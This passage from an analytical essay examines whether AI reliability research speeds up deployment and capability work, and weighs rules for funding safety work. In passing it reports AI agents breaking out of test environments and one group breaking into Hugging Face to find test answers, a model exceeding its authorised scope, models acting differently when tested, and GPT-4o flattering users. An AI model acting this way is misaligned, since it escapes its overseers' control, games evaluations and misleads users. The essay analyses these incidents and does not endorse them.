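Suppose a customer pays $1 to have an AI system do a task and $4 to have an employee check the result. If the system becomes more reliable and checking costs only $2, the total cost falls from $5 to $3. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies charge, is just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. If the customer responded to the total cost in the same way, she would use the system for about two thirds more tasks. If the failure rate had halved, there would still be fewer failures overall, because use would have to double to cancel out the improvement. An elasticity of 1.4 would be enough to double use, and Gan notes that the long-run response may be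 larger than the short-run one. Nobody seems to have measured how customers respond to reliability itself.

There is fairly good evidence that unreliability limits how much freedom companies give AI agents, but little evidence that it stops many companies from buying AI at all.

### When a failure holds up a release

Developers sometimes withhold a model because of results from their own tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, in October 2026. In late September it stopped the launch for safety reasons, according to press reports cited in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

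Keeping to an authorised scope is partly a matter of following instructions reliably, so this was a reliability failure as well as an alignment failure. A fix would have removed OpenAI's stated reason for waiting. This is a more direct route to deployment than persuading hesitant customers, because the model is already capable and only the fault keeps it off the market.

Better reliability would have done less to shorten other delays. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what the model could do, and a more reliable version would have been just as capable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had put off a new model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while it improved its protection against theft of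 the model's weights (the numbers that define it). Research on consistent or well-calibrated answers would not have solved that security problem.

Delaying a new model is expensive for these companies. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $5.7 billion a month, holding back a model that would have raised sales by a tenth would cost nearly $600 million a month.

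This sum makes a fix look like a large contribution to deployment, but it also reduces the counterfactual impact of outside research, because a company losing hundreds of millions of dollars a month has a strong incentive to put its best engineers on the problem. An outside researcher probably has more influence if she published the relevant idea years earlier, when the problem had no commercial value.

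Delays to single models also don't amount to a general slowdown. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company explained that the call was about models that could fully automate AI research, for which it did not consider today's safeguards sufficient. Dagens PS treats the two events as a contradiction that the company had to explain, but the distinction is reasonable if such models really are different in kind.

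So failures delay some releases, and fixing the failures can end the delay. It is unclear how often this happens. What is known about the GPT-6.1 Astra case comes from press reports, and people outside OpenAI don't know how long a fix would have taken or whether the company had other reasons to wait.

### From revenue to research

The remaining question is what a developer does with the money. Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing made this much easier to study. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's accounts that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, about two thirds of its computing costs. Serving paying customers took at most 27%, and free users accounted for the rest.

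Epoch AI, a research organisation, worked out similar figures for 2025 for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, so they are less certain than those for the other two, which come from share listings.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ million) | Research compute ($ million) | Research share of compute | Research compute as a share of revenue |
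|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 95% | 678% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 142 | 79% | 268% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 60% | 91% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,290 | at least 5,930 | at least 66% | at least 36% |

The research share is spending on research compute divided by the sum of that spending and the cost of running models for customers, except in the last row, where Tom's Hardware also counts free users and other computing costs. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research compute, so investors must have paid for it rather than customers. OpenAI also relied on investors, though to a lesser extent. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, repeats figures from a leaked financial statement that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. These figures are second-hand, but if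 they are right, customers covered only about 38% of the costs.

When investors provide most of the money, the effect of extra revenue depends on how they react to it. Good sales may persuade them to invest more, so that each dollar from customers brings in several more from investors. But they might have invested anyway because they were betting on much more powerful models, in which case a somewhat more reliable product adds little. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. This suggests that investors react to commercial results, but technology shares were also falling worldwide at the time.

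In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover its research compute almost three times over. According to Tom's Hardware, 85 cents of each dollar of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Revenue was $15.1 billion higher than in the first half of 2025, and compute for research and internal use was about $4.7 billion higher, or 31 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

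The 31-cent figure doesn't show that the revenue caused the research. Anthropic linked its higher revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so it committed much of the money before the sales arrived. Research also brings in revenue, because it produces the models that the company sells. A growing company may devote a smaller share of its compute to research. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

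In the short run, chips limit Anthropic more than money does. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The company says customer demand exceeds its available compute. If a more reliable Claude brought in more customers tomorrow, Anthropic would have to serve them with chips it already has, possibly taking some from research, or buy short-term capacity, which costs much more. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and this was the main reason it returned to an operating loss.

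The connection is stronger over several years. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, and expects to incur about half of this before December 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. The company needs much higher sales to meet these commitments, and more reliable products are one way to get them. It would presumably have ordered fewer chips if sales had looked weaker.

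Gan's model leaves out the effect of revenue, but its equations can be used to estimate that effect roughly. If reliability research raised Anthropic's revenue by 10% and the company spent 31 cents of each extra dollar on research compute, its research compute would rise by about 8.6%. If that increase lasted for the whole 18-month takeoff period, the period would end about two weeks sooner, compared with six days sooner from technique spillover in Gan's example. A 50% rise in revenue would end it about two months sooner. In the 10% case, the company could cancel the added danger by moving about one percentage point of its compute from customers to safety research.

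The 10% is invented and the 31 cents is only a correlation, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show that the deployment effect could easily be larger than technique spillover and still be modest. It would be much larger if a single advance in reliability opened a whole market, such as unattended office work, as people debating ChatGPT also assumed.

Better reliability can also speed up research without bringing in customers, because developers use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, but that their errors increase the need for oversight. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can run more experiments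 before someone has to check its work. Reliability research would then speed up capability research directly, and safety research too if safety teams use the same agents.

Chan and colleagues think that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because progress on it is harder to measure. Anthropic similarly warns investors that using AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its ability to develop matching safeguards. The size of this effect is even less certain than that of revenue, because code is only one part of research, and having AI write a large share of the code does not speed up the work by an equal amount.

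### Unreliable systems sell anyway

The rapid growth of AI companies is some evidence against the claim that unreliability holds back use. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold on average. Yet the overall reliability scores that Rabanser and colleagues measured rose only slightly over the two years to mid-2026.

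A defender of the deployment effect can answer that growth might have been faster with better agents. The sales are also concentrated where mistakes are easiest to catch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Pan and colleagues note that code is a rare case where a machine can check the result quickly, by compiling the program and running tests. An AI agent that makes a bad insurance decision may get no feedback until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. The boom in coding therefore shows that customers accept unreliable systems when they can easily check the results, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

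Price and general capability also seem to matter more to sales than reliability does, at least over a few months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from July to September, after rising by about 144% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on weaker practical quality than competitors, and mentions users' dislike of several Claude models and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. That is one commentator's judgement, and "practical quality" includes reliability as well as cleverness. Anthropic also cut the cost per task of one model line by about 40% in September, which makes the effect of fewer mistakes even harder to isolate.

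Wider use can also improve safety by revealing faults. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after deployment, when they have already caused serious incidents. Users find problems that a developer's tests miss, especially since models may recognise a test and behave differently. This benefit is smaller when wider use comes from better reliability, because developers learn most from use when failures are visible and the stakes are low. When people use a more reliable system for more important work, developers have fewer failures to learn from, and each one does more harm.

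Visible failures also attract attention that might slow AI development. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that AI agents at leading companies repeatedly broke out of their test environments from July 2026. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a test. Researchers and chief executives called for a slower pace, and AI shares fell sharply after Amodei did so in September. If reliability research had prevented these incidents, it might also have prevented the calls for a slower pace.

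So far, incidents have done little to slow companies down. The same companies kept releasing new models, and investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November. The incidents also harmed other organisations. Anyone who counts lost warnings as a downside of reliability research has to weigh them against the harm the research prevents, and events in 2026 give little reason to think that companies change course much after a warning.

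Anthropic has told investors that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. The second statement may be more informative, because a company selling shares has reason to make the first claim and a legal duty to disclose doubts like the second. Safety spending covers far more than reliability, though, including work that no customer would notice.

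### What a causal study would need

A developer could measure how reliability affects customers by randomly assigning them to one of two versions of the same model, offered at the same price. One version might attempt each task several times and return the most common answer, which would make it more consistent, with the developer covering the extra cost. The developer would record how much customers used the system, how often people checked its work, which permissions they gave it and how many errors got through. Because this method can also raise accuracy, the researchers would need to choose tasks on which average scores stay about the same, or vary accuracy separately in a third group.

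The experiment would have to be large, because spending varies so much between customers. If the natural logarithm of spending has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 5% difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 6,600 customers in each group. The total of more than 13,000 exceeds the number of Anthropic customers who spend $100,000 a year, which is about 11,900. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,700 in each group. Comparing each customer's spending with its own earlier spending would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

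Model updates offer a cheaper test. When an update breaks some customers' agents but not others, reliability changes for reasons unrelated to the customers' plans. Researchers could compare how the two groups used the system afterwards, as long as the update did not also improve the model more for one group than for the other. Companies have the necessary records but rarely publish them.

The effect of extra revenue on capability research would be much harder to establish. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, they all grew at about the same time, and each buys chips long before it knows how well its products will sell. Researchers would need to find a change in revenue unrelated to a company's technical prospects, such as the sudden loss of a large customer for political reasons, and then follow research spending for at least 12 to 18 months. Chan and colleagues recommend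 that AI companies track how they divide their compute and report it to governments in confidence. Regular reports would also show whether a company that gains customers serves them with chips it would otherwise have used for research.

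## The rule of funding only work that favours safety over capability

If some safety projects bring more powerful AI closer, funders need a way to tell which are still worth funding. The usual proposal is to fund work that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The idea began as advice about which technologies to develop first.

### From ordering technologies to sorting research

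In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a ban. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

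Bostrom treated a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, or as an advantage if a responsible country makes it. He also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its dangers, because it could help people manage other dangers. AI safety researchers later used the same principle to sort work within AI.

One objection to the principle predates it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could develop good technology without the bad. He thought the two were so intertwined that the only way to avoid the bad was to end all technological progress. Efforts to keep secret military science apart from open science, he wrote, had succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. That is a short time in the history of nuclear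 weapons, but it is the time between the backflipping robot and ChatGPT, and many AI safety researchers would welcome a delay that long.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapts Bostrom's idea for governments and research funders. Its model is low-emission energy, which people developed early and deliberately to limit climate change. The paper distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology (carbon capture at a power station), from defensive technologies, which reduce its harm without modifying it (a vaccine), and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk (solar power). Reliability research is a safety technology because it changes the AI system itself. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, which Sandbrink and colleagues think is sometimes possible.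 They offer it as one way to generate policy options, not as a substitute for wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach.

Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter that draws on the 2022 paper, looks at when this approach works. Investment can speed up a chosen technology. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, partly because people kept investing in solar power while it was still uncompetitive. Predicting how a technology will be used is harder. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book for the stealth bomber.

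Sandberg concludes that the strategy works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem. It is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often a mixture of good and bad. Even so, he considers AI alignment a very clear case for it, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Reliability research has both features, because it acts directly on errors but in a general-purpose system whose owners will find new uses for it.

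Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the principle to individual AI research projects. A safety method and the capability it adds can end up in the same trained model, unlike a vaccine and a pathogen, which are separate. They therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and capabilities. Safety research, they write, "should consistently improve safety more than it would have been improved by default". They address this to safety researchers and expect others to keep advancing capabilities and focus on the benefits of AI, so it is no objection that AI would stop improving if everybody followed the rule.

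In a series of online essays the same year, Hendrycks and a co-author made "minimal capabilities externalities" one of three pillars of their approach to safety. They wanted the whole machine-learning field to work on safety, and advancing capabilities in the name of safety could do much more damage if a large field did it than if a small group did. Their list of general capabilities includes following clear instructions and being helpful, so by their definition a good deal of reliability research is capabilities research, though they count calibration and honesty as safety goals.

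### Four versions of the rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika put the rule in several ways on a single page, and these are not equivalent. Let S be a model's score for safety and C its score for general capabilities, and let a new method change them by ΔS and ΔC. Let b be the slope of the default trend, meaning the points of safety that come with each extra point of capability when nobody does any dedicated safety work. The rule could then mean any of the following:

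1. Raise the ratio: (S + ΔS) / (C + ΔC) > S / C.
2. Beat the trend: ΔS − bΔC > 0. The left-hand side is the method's surplus.
3. Avoid externalities: ΔS > 0 and ΔC ≈ 0.
4. Lower total risk: ΔR < 0, where R is the probability of a catastrophe once everything the method changes has had its effect.

Suppose a model scores 40 for safety and 80 for capability, and b is 0.5. Researchers can choose from three methods. Method X is a training technique that improves both safety and capability, method Y improves only safety, and method Z makes the model slightly safer but much less capable, perhaps because the model now refuses many ordinary requests.

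| Method | Change in safety | Change in capability | New ratio (was 0.500) | Surplus over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +6 | +10 | 0.511 | 1 |
| Y | +3 | 0 | 0.538 | 3 |
| Z | +2 | −10 | 0.600 | 7 |

All three methods raise the ratio and beat the trend, and Z does best by a wide margin on both measures. But 5 of its 7 points of surplus come from making the model less capable. No company would adopt a method that gives up ten points of capability for two of safety, so Z would have no effect in practice. The same flaw would favour not building AI at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safety is easy if it is the only goal, because an AI that nobody builds can't hurt anyone. The ratio likewise rises without limit as capability falls towards zero.

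Hendrycks and Mazeika probably didn't mean the ratio literally, since they introduce it with "so to speak", and according to the online essays, lowering capabilities is unlikely to help because people are less likely to use such a method. But a funder who ranked proposals by either formula would put Z first. The simplest fix is to give no credit for lost capability. Z's surplus is then 2, and Y comes first. Another is to multiply the surplus by the chance that developers will use the method. If that chance were 90% for X, 60% for Y and 1% for Z, the expected surpluses would be 0.9, 1.8 and 0.07. The second fix is better in principle, because developers do accept some losses, as Anthropic does with its filters against dangerous requests. But it requires someone to guess what developers will do.

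The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the capability score of 80 comes from a multiple-choice test with four options, where blind guessing earns 25. Counting only points above chance turns the 80 into 55. The starting ratio is then 40/55, or 0.727, and method X lowers it to 46/65, or 0.708, even though the same change to the model raised the ratio on the original scale. The surplus doesn't have this problem, because the changes in both scores stay the same wherever the scale starts.

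But the surplus does depend on the scale, such as whether safety is measured in percentage points or in nines. Suppose a model's safety score rises from 99% to 99.9% while its capability rises by 2 points. With b at 0.5, the trend predicts one extra point of safety, and the method delivered only 0.9, so it fails the criterion. Counted in nines, safety has risen from two to three, and the model now fails a tenth as often. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer nines for catastrophic risks. They note that if catastrophes come at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. A straight trend line in percentage points is a poor description of a model that is already close to 100%.

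### How much safety pays for a point of capability?

Most versions of the rule test whether ΔS is larger than k × ΔC. They differ in the value of k, which is the amount of safety a method must add to make up for each point of capability.

For the ratio, k is S/C, and for the trend it is b. Both happen to be 0.5 in the example, so the two rules pass the same methods. If b were 0.3, a method that added 4 points of safety and 10 of capability would beat the trend by 1 point but lower the ratio from 0.500 to 0.489. Avoiding externalities amounts to making k so large that no safety gain can offset a capability gain. Method X gains 6 points of safety and 10 of capability, so it passes if k is below 0.6 and fails if it is above.

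A recent variant sets k at 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) suggests aiming to increase social benefit without widening the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. If the safety score stands in for control, the gap in the example starts at 40. Method X widens it to 44, Y narrows it to 37, and Z narrows it to 28. The requirement of more social benefit would sensibly exclude Z. The paper acknowledges that a steady gap doesn't establish safety and that the condition remains conceptual until someone defines the quantities. The condition also requires AI capability and human control to share a scale, which is a demanding assumption.

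For total risk, k is an empirical quantity, the amount of extra safety needed to offset the danger from one more point of capability, and nobody knows its value. If it is 0.7, Method X beats the trend but still makes the world more dangerous, because its 10 points of capability need 7 points of safety to offset them and it adds only 6. A method that beats the trend produces a model that is safer than an equally capable model would have been, but not necessarily safer than the model it replaces.

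The right comparison depends on whether the capability was coming anyway. If other developers were about to reach a capability of 90 with the usual safety score of 45, method X raises that safety score to 46 and should be compared with the trend. If method X itself takes the model from 80 to 90, it should be compared with the old model, and only the total-risk version counts the extra danger. Most real methods are somewhere in between and bring some of the capability forward by some amount of time. Choosing a version therefore partly means guessing what would have happened without the method.

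Risk also accumulates over time, so a measure that makes each month safer can raise the total risk by prolonging development. A hazard of 1% a month for 20 months gives an 18% chance of catastrophe, while half that hazard for 60 months gives 26%. Gan modelled a rule that caps the monthly risk from AI development. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main calculation, the cap slows development so much that it raises the total probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, although the comparison depends on how the model scales its hazards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that an extra year before superintelligent AI might well help, but that if alignment research has diminishing returns, another year of it will eventually remove less risk than other dangerous technologies add in that year.

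So a funder who wants to lower total risk can't do it by scoring methods alone. The total-risk version of the rule is the one that matters, but nobody can calculate it, and the other versions are substitutes for it. The version that avoids capabilities externalities is the easiest to defend under this uncertainty, because a method that improves safety without changing capability passes whatever the value of k. Its drawback is that it rejects every method like method X.

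### Do safety researchers need more capable models?

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities because the problems they care about appear only in models that can reason and plan well. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that this isn't necessary, because researchers can study plenty of neglected safety problems with existing models. They add that general capabilities aren't neglected, so safety researchers can leave that work to others and use the better models when they arrive. The online essays allow that if safety research ever becomes unable to progress without more capability, there would be more reason to accept the side effects.

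RLHF is some evidence for the objection, since the more ambitious methods that build on it needed much larger models than Christiano had expected. But it also supports the reply, since researchers could have left RLHF to others in the meantime, as Christiano conceded.

One of RLHF's early developers took a position between the two in an online discussion with Hendrycks. He was sympathetic to the view that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models just to study their problems sooner, since much of the apparent value of doing such work early is the satisfaction of getting the easy results first, and those results will still be there next year. But he thought it would be a mistake to indefinitely avoid every project with a side effect on capability, because then nobody would ever get the easy results in those areas. I think that is right as far as it goes, and it makes the question when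 to do such work rather than whether to do it at all.

Speeding up also has a downside for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers double their pace, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Fierce competition also pulls people and computing power towards capabilities. These harms outweigh the benefit of earlier access to more capable models if researchers mostly lack time with the models they already have, but not if they mostly lack models in which the dangerous behaviour occurs at all. By 2026, commercial agents were breaking out of their test environments, so a shortage of such models was implausible.

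### Should careful developers race ahead?

Another defence of capability work is that somebody will build powerful AI, so it is better for a careful developer to do it. Bostrom's exception for responsible countries is an early form of this argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a research team that believes it has the purest motives and must therefore stay ahead of its competitors. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they say, putting the extra resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

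The race models give some support to the careful developer's case, because a leader can put more effort into safety the further ahead it is. But the leader has to use its lead for safety, and helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can backfire. Each developer also decides for itself whether it is the responsible one, so a rule that exempts careful developers will exempt nearly every developer that asks.

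The objection does show that the effect of a capability gain depends on who gets it. The formulas treat ΔC as one number, but a method that helps only the leading developer can have the opposite effect on the race from one that helps everyone behind it. A published method usually reaches everyone, so the objection is a better defence of a company's private work than of a university grant.

### Does the rule exclude useful work?

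The same early developer of RLHF objected that a strict rule would exclude a lot of good research. He compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability with an equally laborious one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. He preferred the second, and proposed judging work by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is the exchange rate between the two. With his numbers, the first project is better only if X is above 9, so anyone who insists on zero externalities is in effect claiming that a unit of capability does at least nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. He complained that he had seen no reasonable estimates to support giving capability that much weight.

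In Gan's model of a single laboratory, which provides only one estimate, a strict rule would forbid the extra safety compute even though that compute removes far more risk than its spillover adds.

The RLHF developer also doubted that the total effect was large. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even adding 10% more people to capabilities work might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much. Another participant replied that some of the most valuable ideas come from people concerned with safety, and gave the developer's own early work on human feedback as an example.

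There are still two good arguments for strictness. The essays' first argument is that funders give up little by following the rule, because by the essays' count more than a dozen lines of research hardly affect general capabilities. This is persuasive to the extent that those lines include the most important problems.

The other argument comes from what Sandberg calls the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can release a harmful method, the harm depends on the most mistaken judgement in the group. Suppose ten teams each have a method that would do net harm, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging its own as beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%. A strict rule leaves less room for such mistakes than a case-by-case estimate of X. Sandberg uses the same reasoning to support funding protective work, since a good project needs only one willing funder.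 If ten funders each have a 30% chance of backing it, it has a 97% chance of being funded. This suggests being strict about what to publish and fairly relaxed about which clean projects to fund.

As a middle ground between a veto and no rule, a funder can require more safety from methods that add more capability. She would still have to pick k, but she could check whether her decision changes between, say, 0.5 and 5. Method Y passes at both values, while Method X passes only at 0.5 and so deserves a closer look.

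### Better products with the same scores

All the formulas share an omission that matters a great deal for reliability research. They count general capabilities and leave out the deployment effect.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 insurance queries and gets 800 right. It claims to be 95% sure of every answer, so the insurer has to check all of them. Researchers then improve its calibration. It still gets 800 right, but it now reports high confidence on 700 answers, of which 670 are right, and low confidence on the other 300, of which 130 are right. The insurer checks only those 300. Capability hasn't changed, so ΔC is 0, and the assistant has improved on calibration, which is a safety measure. The method therefore passes every version of the rule that relies on scores. But it has also cut the cost of checking by 70%, which may persuade the insurer to buy the product for all its branches.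 And 30 wrong answers that a person would previously have checked now go out unchecked.

An early developer of RLHF argued directly against Hendrycks that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any robustness work that helps real systems makes them more valuable. He thought the same of work on honesty, because confident falsehoods were a major obstacle for a company like Google.

Hendrycks answered that making AI more valuable is not the same as making it more capable. He and his co-author had already conceded in the essays that safer AI sells better, so improving safety alone could bring dangerous AI closer. They called this effect very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. They also warned against worrying about every such effect, because the same reasoning would count against discussing the dangers of AI. That discussion also draws attention and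 perhaps investment to AI, and nobody thinks this is a reason to keep the dangers secret. Hendrycks added that general capabilities can at least be measured.

The warning about proving too much is a good argument against rejecting work merely because it sells, but it doesn't justify ignoring sales. The rough calculation from Gan's equations suggested that the deployment effect is larger than technique spillover. If so, the rule measures the smaller of the two side effects, at least for research that customers notice. Ignoring sales matters much less for work on hidden goals or dangerous knowledge, which few customers would pay extra for.

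The rule could in principle include a term for revenue, so that a method would have to satisfy ΔS > kΔC + mΔD, where ΔD is the extra spending by customers and m is the safety needed to offset each unit of it. This doesn't help much at present, since nobody has measured how customers respond to reliability. Hendrycks's preference for what he can measure is understandable, but it makes passing the rule weaker evidence for a calibration project than for most others.

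### If companies would do it anyway

People often defend reliability research by saying that AI companies want reliable products and would develop them regardless, so an outside researcher can't have sped up progress much. But if the market would have supplied the improvement anyway, the research also does little good.

Suppose a project brings an improvement forward by t months, and that in each of those months the improvement does g units of good and h units of harm. Its net effect is t × (g − h). If g is 10 and h is 4, a project two months ahead of the companies does 12 units of net good, and one two years ahead does 144. If g and h are reversed, the projects do the same amounts of net harm. How soon companies would have done the work themselves therefore changes the size of the effect but not its sign. This also applies to the criticism that reliability research gives companies a free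 service. If they would soon have done the work themselves, the service was worth little and can't have accelerated them much.

The symmetry fails when the good and the harm would have arrived at different times without the project. A project might make an agent less prone both to everyday slips, which customers notice, and to very rare disasters, which they don't. Without it, companies might have fixed the slips within 3 months but taken 36 to prevent the disasters. Even if the faster sales from fixing the slips do 4 units of harm a month and the protection against disasters does only 1 unit of good, the project does 36 units of good and 12 of harm. The harm can also last longer than the good. A leading company may have been about to make its own model more reliable, so that publishing the method mainly helps weaker competitors, who would have needed years to develop it.

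For reliability research, it may be more useful to ask which improvements companies are slow to make than to compare scores. In their advice on choosing problems, Hendrycks and Mazeika expect neglect where a problem concerns rare but very damaging events, where the harm falls on people other than the buyer or lies far in the future, or where colleagues don't consider the problem respectable. Consistency on routine office tasks has none of these features, while dependable behaviour in very rare emergencies has at least the first.

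On this view, a rise in general capabilities is partly a sign that other people will do the work. Hendrycks said that if adversarial robustness became the best way to raise the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should move on to something else. Commercial interest is a less dependable sign, because it can push a company to correct a chatbot's arithmetic but also to make it flatter its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A researcher who assumed that customers' demand for truthful products would make chatbots honest would have been wrong in that case.

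## How researchers, funders and laboratories apply the rule

Most people who apply the rule judge the balance for themselves, without calculating it. The most detailed record of such judgements comes from the X-risk sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022 for researchers to fill in about their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.

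### The X-risk sheet

The sheet has 15 questions. Questions 1 to 8 are about how the work could make advanced AI safer and how likely it is to succeed, questions 9 to 14 are about the safety-capabilities balance, and question 15 is for other remarks.

For question 9, authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the simplest way is to argue that safety improves and that the side effect on capabilities is negligible. For question 10, "red teaming", authors argue against themselves by describing a way in which the work could speed up general capabilities or bring an existential risk closer. The next four questions have boxes to tick:

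- Question 11, general tasks: does the work make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Question 12, general goals: does it help with any of 19 listed aims, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and executing clear instructions?
- Question 13, correlation with general aptitude: among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill?
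- Question 14, safety via capabilities: does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them?

Question 13 uses people as a guide because they are the general intelligences we already know. If intelligent people tend to be good at a task, a machine that gets better at it may be becoming more intelligent in general. A tick in any of the four boxes counts against the work but is not decisive, and the sheet has no total score or pass mark.

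Question 8 also matters for reliability research. Researchers tick it if their approach strongly trades off against general capabilities or economic value, since companies under competitive pressure would then be unlikely to adopt it. Reliability research does well on this question because customers want reliable systems, and critics expect it to speed up deployment for the same reason. Researchers on a calibration project could leave boxes 8 and 11 to 14 empty, and a reader would learn about the effect on sales only if the researchers mentioned it under question 10.

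Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in sheets for several existing papers. They write that adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training considerably more expensive, and conclude that it "directly improves the safety-capabilities balance". But they also tick question 8, explaining that most real uses of image classification do without adversarial training because of these drawbacks. Their answer to question 9 therefore counts lost capability in the method's favor, as the ratio version of the rule does. The method's actual effect on safety is small as long as few people use it.

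Another example is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Its developers changed a widely used software library so that the language model GPT-2 could produce text faster. They acknowledge in the sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, but they left question 12 unticked because other tools already offered similar speed. This argument about counterfactual impact is reasonable, but researchers can make it about almost any small improvement.

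### How authors answered

The authors of four papers from 2022 and 2023 answered the same questions with very different amounts of candour.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthened or weakened those patterns to change its behaviour. Under question 9 they write that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed and only its behaviour is nudged. Elsewhere in the paper they report beating the model's ordinary accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points, but they do not mention this result in their answer on the balance. The gain is in honesty if the model already had the right answers and the method only made it give them, but truthfulness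 scores also reflect accuracy, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned.

A researcher can leave a model unchanged and still make the whole system more capable. Lightman and colleagues, for example, solved more mathematics problems by choosing better among the solutions that one model wrote.

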